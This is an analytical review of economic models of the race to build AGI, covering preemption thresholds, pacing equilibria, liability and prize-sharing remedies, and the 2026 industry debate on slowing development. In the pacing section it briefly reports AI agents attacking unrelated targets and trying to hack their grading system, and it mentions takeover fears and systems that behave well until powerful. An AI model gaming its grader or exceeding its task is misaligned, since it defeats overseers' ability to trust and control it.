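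Governments could instead keep the firms separate and hold them to a common limit on speed. But competitors who meet to agree on research limits might also agree on prices. Gan suggests that competition authorities distinguish between the two kinds of agreement. He notes that American guidance already weighs the effects of some joint standards work instead of banning it outright. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

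In the fixed-pool illustration, going from five firms to two lowers the chance of disaster by about 6 percentage points, and removing the last rival lowers it by another 10. The largest gain in safety therefore comes from creating a monopoly, which also concentrates power the most.

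## Deploying first when everyone shares the ruin

The firms in the budget models choose how carefully to build AGI. In *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), two players, meant to represent the United States and China, instead choose when to deploy it. Tan revised the paper in May 2026 and renamed it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Its main result is that the size of a disaster that would ruin both players has no effect on when they deploy.

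Tan starts from the theory of real options, which treats an irreversible investment, such as opening a mine, as a right that the investor can use now or later. Waiting is valuable when the future is uncertain, because the investor may learn that the project is bad before committing to it. In 2002 the economist Weeds showed that enough uncertainty can make even two rivals in a winner-take-all patent race delay investing. AGI is an extremely uncertain investment, so Tan tries to explain why governments are speeding up when, by this logic, they should be hesitating.

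### Why the size of the disaster drops out

The value of AGI, *V*, changes at random over time. With probability *q*, a deployed AGI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human welfare, and causes a disaster. Safety research lowers *q* according to *q* = *e*^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time spent on research and *λ* is the speed of learning. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, *q* falls to one half after about seven years and to one quarter after about 14.

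The first player to deploy is the leader and pays a sunk cost *I*. The other, the follower, pays nothing and gets a share *S* of the value. A disaster costs each player *D*, whoever deployed. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *q*)(1 − *S*)*V* − *qD* − *I*

follower: (1 − *q*)*SV* − *qD*.

A player prefers leading to following when the first payoff is larger than the second. Since −*qD* appears in both, it cancels, and the two are equal when

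*V* = *I* / [(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*S*)].

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. Above it, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so. The formula doesn't include *D*, but the chance of a disaster still matters because a misaligned AGI earns its owner nothing.

A second threshold marks the point at which deployment pays for itself. The leader's payoff is above zero only when

*V* > (*I* + *qD*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *S*)].

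This survival threshold does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A player in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

Suppose the follower gets no share, the chance of alignment is one half, the sunk cost is 1 and *D* is 100. The preemption threshold is then 2 and the survival threshold is 102. If AGI is worth 50, the leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −50, so each player would rather lead.

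The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, here 100. (The revised paper reverses the subtraction, which would make the width negative.) If *D* were 1,000, the width would be 1,000 too. A worse disaster therefore doesn't change how the players behave, but it widens the range of values at which that behaviour is ruinous.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that the region exists when *D* > *IS*/[(1 − 2*S*)*q*]. With no follower share, any loss above zero is enough. With a share of 20 percent and the other numbers as before, *D* has to exceed only about 0.67. Tan gives a different condition, which depends on *V* and so describes when a particular value of *V* falls inside the region. Even for that purpose, it is slightly wrong when the follower gets a share, because it uses 1 − 2*S* where the leader's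 break-even point requires 1 − *S*.

### What if nobody deploys?

Whether a player leads or follows, somebody deploys AGI, so both payoffs include the expected loss from a disaster. The comparison leaves out the case in which both players wait.

Suppose both players get 0 if they both wait. At a value of 50, a player whose rival waits gets 0 by waiting and −26 by deploying. Waiting is then the best reply to waiting, so both waiting is an equilibrium, as is the race.

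The table extends this one-off game to other values of AGI. It assumes a coin toss decides which player leads if both try to deploy at once.

| Value of AGI | Leader | Follower | Average if both try | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50.5 | −50 | −50.25 | Waiting is always better |
| 50 | −26 | −50 | −38 | Stag hunt |
| 150 | 24 | −50 | −13 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 250 | 74 | −50 | 12 | Both deploy and gain on average |

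The suicide region, from 2 to 102, is exactly the range in which this game is a stag hunt. In that range, how sure a player must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too depends heavily on the size of the disaster, *D*. At a value of 50, a player should wait if it is more than 32 percent sure that its rival will. If *D* were 1,000 instead of 100, 2.5 percent would be enough.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, Tan sets the payoff of a country that does not strike at about zero, because the threat of retaliation preserves the status quo. The threshold for a first strike is then (*I* + *qD*)/(1 − *q*), which rises with *D*. This is the same formula as the survival threshold with no follower share, so the two cases differ only in what a player expects to happen if it holds back.

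Tan replies that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. That is a good reason to fear coming second, but it does not show that the rival is about to deploy. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan's plain-language version of the argument, describes the alternative to racing as "guaranteed defeat", but defeat is guaranteed only if the other side goes ahead.

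The RAND model, which Tan cites in the revised paper, leads to a different conclusion. In the games of Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, a large enough shared cost makes mutual restraint stable, but Tan concludes that no cost is large enough. Which conclusion holds depends on whether a player who waits can expect its rival to wait too. If the rival will deploy regardless, Tan is right, and the RAND matrix gives the same result.

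Statements by two prominent developers fit the stag hunt better. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man speaks for a government. Still, someone in the position Tan describes would have no use for a rival's promise to stop.

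Tan's argument is stronger than the one-off game suggests, because restraint also has to last. Suppose both players expect AGI to be worth more than 102 next year, with *q* still at one half. Deploying will then be the better choice even against a rival that waits. A player who expects its rival to deploy then does better by moving slightly earlier, because it loses almost nothing if it leads and 50 if it follows. The rival can reason the same way and move earlier still, and this repeats until deployment happens when AGI is worth only 2.

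Safety research does not remove the problem. At a value of 50, deployment becomes worthwhile once *q* falls below about 33 percent, and the players could start racing to deploy first well before that. To wait longer, they would need something Tan's payoffs leave out, such as an agreement on who will deploy and who gets what, or a way to notice a rival's preparations in time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can see and respond to each other's moves, a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing.

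The same distinction matters for "warning shots", limited disasters that some people hope would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a grid-management system that cuts power to hospitals. Tan expects such events to fail as deterrents because they would only raise the players' estimate of *D*, and *D* cancels out.

A warning shot could also raise their estimate of *q*, which does not cancel. But if *q* rose from 50 to 90 percent, the preemption threshold would rise only from 2 to 10. With AGI worth 50, the players would keep racing until they put the chance of disaster above 98 percent. A warning shot is more likely to help if both governments see it and each knows the other has seen it, because raising *D* would then lower the confidence each needs before it is willing to wait.

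### A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival

The cancellation requires AGI to be equally dangerous whoever deploys it. Tan drops this assumption to study what the paper calls the saviour's trap. Let *q*₁ be the chance of disaster if a player deploys its own system and *q*₂ the chance if its rival deploys. With no follower share, leading is better than following by

(1 − *q*₁)*V* − *I* + (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*D*.

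The last term is the saviour premium, which is the expected loss that a player believes it prevents by going first. It lowers the preemption threshold to

[*I* − (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*D*] / (1 − *q*₁).

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of causing a disaster at 50 percent and its rival's at 51. With *D* at 100, the premium is 1, which is enough to cover the sunk cost, and the threshold falls from 2 to 0. The developer would deploy an AGI that has no commercial value, and that it thinks is as likely as not to cause a disaster, just to stop a rival whose risk it puts one percentage point higher.

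The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a disaster have the strongest motive to hurry. By the same formula, a developer that believed it was the more dangerous one would hold back. If it put its own risk at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, its threshold would be 27.5. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one is mistaken.

Tan connects this with what Bostrom and colleagues called the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016, in which well-meaning people who can each act alone take a harmful step too often. Tan's real-world examples are Amodei's case for staying at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman's argument that an American-led AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian ones.

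The motive also appears in company policy. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In a copy from August 2026, Anthropic keeps the argument and adds that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

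GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, reports a second reason for the change. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

Anthropic also expects a developer who falls behind to lose its ability to do safety research, which Tan's model leaves out. This could make staying in the race worthwhile even if the leader's system were no safer than its rival's. Both arguments, however, depend on others carrying on. With AGI worth 50 and a 50 percent risk, a developer whose rival is waiting still gets −26 by deploying, and being safer than that rival prevents no catastrophe because the rival isn't going to deploy.

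Going first can be the right choice for such a developer. If somebody is certain to deploy and one side really is safer, everyone is better off if that side leads. The harm comes from developers wrongly believing they are the safer side, and from haste, because each year cut from safety research raises *q* in Tan's model.

### The planner's threshold

Tan's social planner adds the two players' payoffs together. The follower's share then drops out, since it only moves value from one player to the other, but the loss from a disaster now counts twice. The planner deploys only if

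*V* > (*I* + 2*qD*) / (1 − *q*),

which is 202 in the example. A player that deployed only when it expected to gain would start at 102, and the race starts at 2. Even a leader that takes its own ruin fully into account therefore deploys too early, because it ignores the same ruin on the other side. The planner in turn ignores everyone else. If bystanders would lose another 1,000, the threshold would be 1,202.

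Deployment only breaks even at these thresholds, so waiting is usually better. At a value of 202 and a 50 percent risk, the planner's expected gain is zero. If research halved the risk to 25 percent and the value stayed the same, the expected gain would be 100.5. The planner's formula leaves out the value of waiting, which real options theory is designed to measure.

### Liability for the leader

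Tan's first remedy is a private liability *M* that falls only on a leader whose AGI is misaligned. Because the follower never pays it, it does not cancel out when a firm compares leading with following. With no follower share, the preemption threshold becomes (*I* + *qM*)/(1 − *q*), which equals the planner's threshold when *M* = 2*D*. In the example, the leader would have to be liable for 200.

An ordinary pollution charge would be half as much. It would make the leader pay only for the loss of 100 that its disaster causes the other player, on the assumption that the leader's own loss of 100 already deters it. In Tan's race, a player's own loss doesn't deter it, because each player expects to suffer that loss whoever deploys. The liability therefore has to cover both losses. If a player could count on its rival to wait, its own loss would deter it again, and a liability of 100 would be enough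 to keep it from deploying below 202.

Smaller amounts also help. When the value is 50, a liability of 48 makes leading no better than following. Tan therefore treats the result as a direction for policy and concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

Nobody would be left to collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes making developers put up the money before they deploy. A developer would place capital in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, out of its own reach. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong, and get it back after a safe deployment.

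Tan gives two reasons why this should deter even the worst outcomes. First, a developer cannot reliably estimate the probabilities of a survivable disaster and of extinction when it deploys, so it cannot dismiss extinction and plan only for the survivable disaster. Second, both would come from the same underlying misalignment, so a certificate that makes one less likely should also make the other less likely.

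The second reason holds only if the certificate is reliable. Tests that catch ordinary failures might miss a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. The proposal also doesn't quite match the formula. In the formula, the leader pays only if its AGI is misaligned, which happens half the time. Under the proposal, an uncertified developer is certain to lose its deposit. A certain loss of 100 has the same effect as an even chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be half as large.

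Tan worries mainly that the prize for winning remains, and a leader that expects total dominance may think it worth the forfeited money. Kapelko points out that all of these remedies need an authority able to impose them, and there is none above the United States and China.

### A share for the follower

The second remedy is to give the follower part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's when

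*S* = *qD* / (*I* + 2*qD*).

In the example this is 49.5 percent, or very nearly an equal split. Smaller shares do surprisingly little.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 49% | 100 |
| 49.5% | 202 |

Once the disaster cancels out, only the sunk cost deters a player, and that cost is tiny compared with the prize. A cost of 1 outweighs the advantage of leading only when that advantage is close to zero.

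At exactly half, nobody ever deploys, because the leader pays the sunk cost and gets no more than the follower. Tan would rather err on this side, reasoning that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, unlike those from a global catastrophe. But never deploying a technology that had become safe would also be a loss, and a small extra payment to cover the leader's costs would prevent it.

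The two remedies work better together. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the liability needed to reach the planner's threshold falls from 200 to 99.

Kapelko proposes a third route, making AGI safer instead of changing the prize or the penalty. A matchmaker would help labs share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Kapelko proves that this closes the suicide region in finite time if the follower gets some share and the research does not speed up capabilities too much. The target is demanding, because with a follower's share of 20 percent and the other numbers as before, the chance of disaster would have to fall below about 0.3 percent.

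Tan also considers verification, such as independent safety audits and monitoring of computing hardware. A leader that knows its rival is years away from a working system can ignore the preemption threshold and take its time. Near the finish, the same knowledge may be dangerous, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. If the follower gets no share of the prize, it has little to lose by doing so. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

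## Racing or pacing when rivals can watch and respond

Tan concluded that the risk of shared catastrophe never slows a race, because each player expects the other to deploy anyway. But AI developers see each other's releases and can respond to them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, each knowing what the other has done so far. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

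### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm has a capability *A*, which grows at a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety research needs two years to catch up with one year of full-speed development.

The model has no finish line. Firm *i*, whose rival is firm *j*, earns profit continuously at the rate

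exp(*αAᵢ* − *βAⱼ*).

Development costs nothing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The danger depends on the distance *D* between the more capable firm and the safety threshold. The hazard is

*λ*(*D*) = 0 when *D* ≤ 0

*λ*(*D*) = *λ*₀ + *h*(*D*) when *D* > 0,

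where *λ*₀ is a jump at the threshold and *h* starts at zero and may rise with distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under **racing**, both firms always develop at full speed. Under **pacing**, firms that are tied at the threshold advance at speed *g*, which keeps the hazard at zero. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. Knowing this, the leader does whatever is best for itself, which may be to hold back at once, to race a little further first, or to race forever if safety is too far behind.

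### When a tied pair would rather pace

Suppose both firms are at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate *r*. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), so each firm is worth

1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)].

If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but a constant hazard *λ* acts like an addition to the discount rate, so each firm is worth

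1/[*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)].

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right side is the profit growth that the two firms give up by pacing. With *α* − *β* at 0.03 and *g* at 0.5, it is 1.5 percent a year. With *r* at 0.10, each firm is worth 11.8 times its current yearly profit if both pace. If both race, each is worth 12.5 times that profit at a hazard of 1 percent and 10 times at 3 percent.

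When the hazard rises with distance, the same inequality applies to the **effective hazard**, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

Both firms in the example prefer racing together to pacing together, even though a hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Their racing is therefore not a failure to cooperate, but they count only their own lost profits. Each would prefer joint pacing if it also counted losses to others of about eight times its current yearly profit, which is small for a catastrophe.

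### What each firm does on its own

A joint preference for pacing doesn't guarantee that either firm will pace. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm can gain by deviating, whatever the current position. They find two cut-offs for the effective hazard, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.06 and *β* is 0.03, these are 1.5 and 3 percent a year.

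| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Yes | No |
| 1.5% to 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 3% | No | Yes |

The lower cut-off matches the joint preference because a tied firm that races always gets at least the payoff from a joint race. If its rival holds back, it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much. So neither firm will keep pacing if pacing is worth less than a joint race.

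The upper cut-off comes from the case of a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. But because the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more than the pair gives up when both slow down. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds the growth the leader gives up.

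Between the cut-offs, the firms are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the threshold and slightly ahead. The table shows the leader's value relative to its current rate of profit. The first row follows from their formula, and they report the other two.

| Leader | Follower | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | Catches up, then paces | 0.370 |
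| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

Slowing down pays for this leader only if the follower will slow down too once it has caught up.

Firms can also base their choices on everything that has happened so far. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off and both firms prefer pacing to racing, they can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Very patient firms can sometimes do better by taking turns at risky development. When the hazard is below the lower cut-off and firms discount the future heavily enough, tied firms at the threshold always end up racing forever.

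Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. A tied firm can guarantee itself the payoff from racing, but it can guarantee itself more by pausing and letting its rival take the lead. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, and its incentive to avoid one also protects the firm that paused. Repeating this argument raises the guaranteed payoff further. If the chance of disaster were too high, expected profits would be too small to give both firms their guaranteed payoffs, so their strategies could not be an equilibrium.

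This limit applies to firms that start tied at the threshold, if *r* exceeds *α* and *g* exceeds one half. It comes from what the firms stand to lose, so it may still allow far more risk than the public would accept.

### Faster safety progress, patience and late starts

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that pace can grow faster. The next table keeps *α* at 0.06 and *β* at 0.03, and assumes a constant hazard above the threshold.

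| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Equilibria at a hazard of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 4.8% | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress cannot always eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the safety threshold, faster progress also makes racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, so each year of racing adds less danger. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

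Patience doesn't affect the cut-offs, and it doesn't affect the effective hazard if the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows the further firms race, patience raises the effective hazard, because patient firms give more weight to the larger risks that come later. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each year of joint racing. If firms discount at 10 percent a year, the effective hazard is 1.9 percent, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the effective hazard is 3.2 percent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

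Restraint also has to start early enough. Tied firms that are already above the threshold have to forgo growth and still face the danger while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example with *g* at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 2 percent, they would be willing to wait up to about 1.8 years, and would prefer to race forever if safety needed longer than that. At a hazard of 3 percent, they would be willing to wait up to 4.4 years.

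### The proposal to pace the frontier

The proposal that prompted the model followed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition by AI company employees. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face that alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

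Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

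*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk's whole response was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt* (2026), Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported a slowdown, but the executives did not all agree on how to achieve it.

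David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the most direct challenge. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission or an antitrust exemption. He added that they already had commercial reasons to do so, including their liability for damaging cyberattacks and customers' demand for predictable products.

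Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made the related criticism that Anthropic had promised on its own only to let others inspect its work, while the steps that would slow development depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wanted a government waiver of antitrust law so that competitors could discuss limits. Altman later said that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start reassuring the public, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

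Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports Sacks. When the hazard is above the lower cut-off, two firms can pace without a contract or a regulator, as long as each can see what the other is doing and expects it to respond in kind. But when the hazard is between the two cut-offs, slowing down hurts the leader if its rival keeps racing. A firm could therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Talks could help it believe that its rival would follow.

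Other critics suspected that the companies wanted to protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that would slow improvements to their paid subscriptions.

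The model cannot settle the consumers' complaint because it leaves consumers out. It also leaves out a possible motive for a cartel, since development costs nothing in the model and firms save no money by slowing down. Real companies spend heavily on development, so they might gain from a joint slowdown even if there were no danger.

Smaller developers objected that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that freezing this gap would make it hard to compete.

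Unlike such a freeze, pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model allows the follower to develop at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger because only the most capable system determines the hazard. In their example, the leader's value is 0.370 when it lets the follower catch up, but would be 0.400 if an agreement held both firms to speed *g* and preserved the gap. A leader therefore has a reason to prefer rules that also hold back its weaker rivals, which gives some support to the critics' suspicion.

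Another objection to pacing is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called for a negotiated freeze that would include China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries, but their model has only two players and no new entrants. If two American firms paced while a third developer caught up and kept racing, the danger would return, and the two firms would have given up growth only to delay it.

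At the end of November, Amodei (2026) answered some of his critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he announced voluntary measures and outlined a law for frontier developers, going beyond the voluntary White House Accord of September. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company would wait longer if the improvements were insufficient.

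This slowdown was real but short, and it did not depend on a rival's promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* noted that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing ever more powerful models after the September essay.

### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

Companies often have stronger models in the lab than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it begins to affect profits and risk.

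Suppose both firms are pacing, and each will race forever once it sees the other racing. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds, and the longer the lag, the larger the lead.

With the earlier values (*r* = 0.10, *α* = 0.06, *β* = 0.03 and *g* = 0.5), their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag |
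|---|---|
| 1.6% a year | 10 months |
| 2% a year | 4.6 years |
| 2.5% a year | 12 years |

Pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag when the hazard is below 1.5 percent a year, and it is an equilibrium at every lag when the hazard is 3 percent or more. The lags in the table are long because profits grow slowly in this example. If every rate were ten times as high, the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium would be under six months for a hazard of 20 percent a year.

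Joint racing is an equilibrium however short the lag, so openness can make pacing possible but cannot guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart. In that model, a delay in learning that a rival has stopped can also prolong the race, because the firms fight a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

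Outside evaluators could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress in this way. Anthropic has given six researchers from the evaluation organisation METR employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but argued that neither had provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. For pacing to work as it does in the model, rivals also need to learn how capable a company's internal models are, which an evaluator's report on safety practices may not cover.

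OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It has also begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes this will become a shared measure of AI progress. If other companies published comparable figures before releasing their models, each could notice sooner when a rival sped up.

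The assumption that a model is dangerous only after deployment is doubtful. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. If a model can cause a disaster before it is deployed, a firm that races in secret endangers itself sooner, which gives it a reason not to. But its rival faces the same danger without knowing it needs to respond.

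### When safety depends on what the firms do

Real companies, unlike the firms in the model, can speed up safety progress. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in the months before Amodei's second essay and was moving more than 100 others. If a firm could raise *g* this way, pacing would become more attractive to both firms. But the other firm could benefit without funding the work, so each might do too little of it.

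Progress in safety research may also depend on how capable AI models are. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a pause helps only once models are advanced enough to study, and a long one may bring diminishing returns. In the race model, by contrast, each year of waiting adds the same amount of safety progress.

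The model also holds the firms' top speed constant, although AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose this help doubled the top speed but did not speed up safety research. With *g* at 0.5 and a constant hazard, racing firms would outpace safety by 1.5 units a year instead of 0.5. The two cut-offs would triple, from 1.5 and 3 percent to 4.5 and 9 percent, so firms would tolerate much more danger before they chose to pace.

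Amodei's proposed law would address this by making developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He suggests 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

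## How much of the race comes from the prize and how much from uncounted risk

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no first-mover prize, and the shared disaster cancels out in Tan's model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both a prize and a shared hazard, then removes each in turn to see how much the labs slow down.

Under the model's main assumptions, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

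### Three uses for the same chips

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent. Each lab chooses its capability share once, and the rest goes to serving customers.

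Research speeds up because improved models help with it and because each lab's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. A lab that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power therefore finishes the race only about four months later.

Danger comes from each month a model is in use and from each step of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

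Delay therefore gives the labs more safety knowledge at each step but exposes them to danger for longer. The cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period, is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. At racing speed, an extra month of delay lowers this figure by about 0.11 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the **value of a month**, *V*. Here it is 0.083, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, *V* would be negative and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

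A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π. A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π),

where *r* is the discount rate, *T* the lab's arrival date and *p* its chance of winning the prize. Each lab counts only its own loss.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

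Suppose *B* is 100 and the prize is 300, which matches Gan's assumption that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Three evenly matched labs then expect 200 each if they survive.

A lab that arrives a month sooner than planned gains in two ways. It gets its money earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent of the 200 it expects, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Its chance of winning the prize also rises by 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of the 200. The total gain is 2.75 percent.

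Speeding up also raises the cumulative hazard, by *V* if all three labs arrive a month sooner and by *V*/3 if only one does. The lab therefore keeps speeding up as long as *V*/3 is less than 2.75 percent, that is, as long as *V* is less than 8.25 percent.

For *N* labs, let *π* be the prize's share of the industry's value. Let *κ* (kappa) measure how much a head start matters, so that each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*κ*). Arriving a month sooner then gains a lab *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* and costs it *V*/*N*. The two are equal when

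*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right side the lab's hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least that high. Without the contest, *κ* is 0 and the hurdle is *Nr*. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change. The calculation also includes the damage to every lab's stake, so the hurdle is just *r*.

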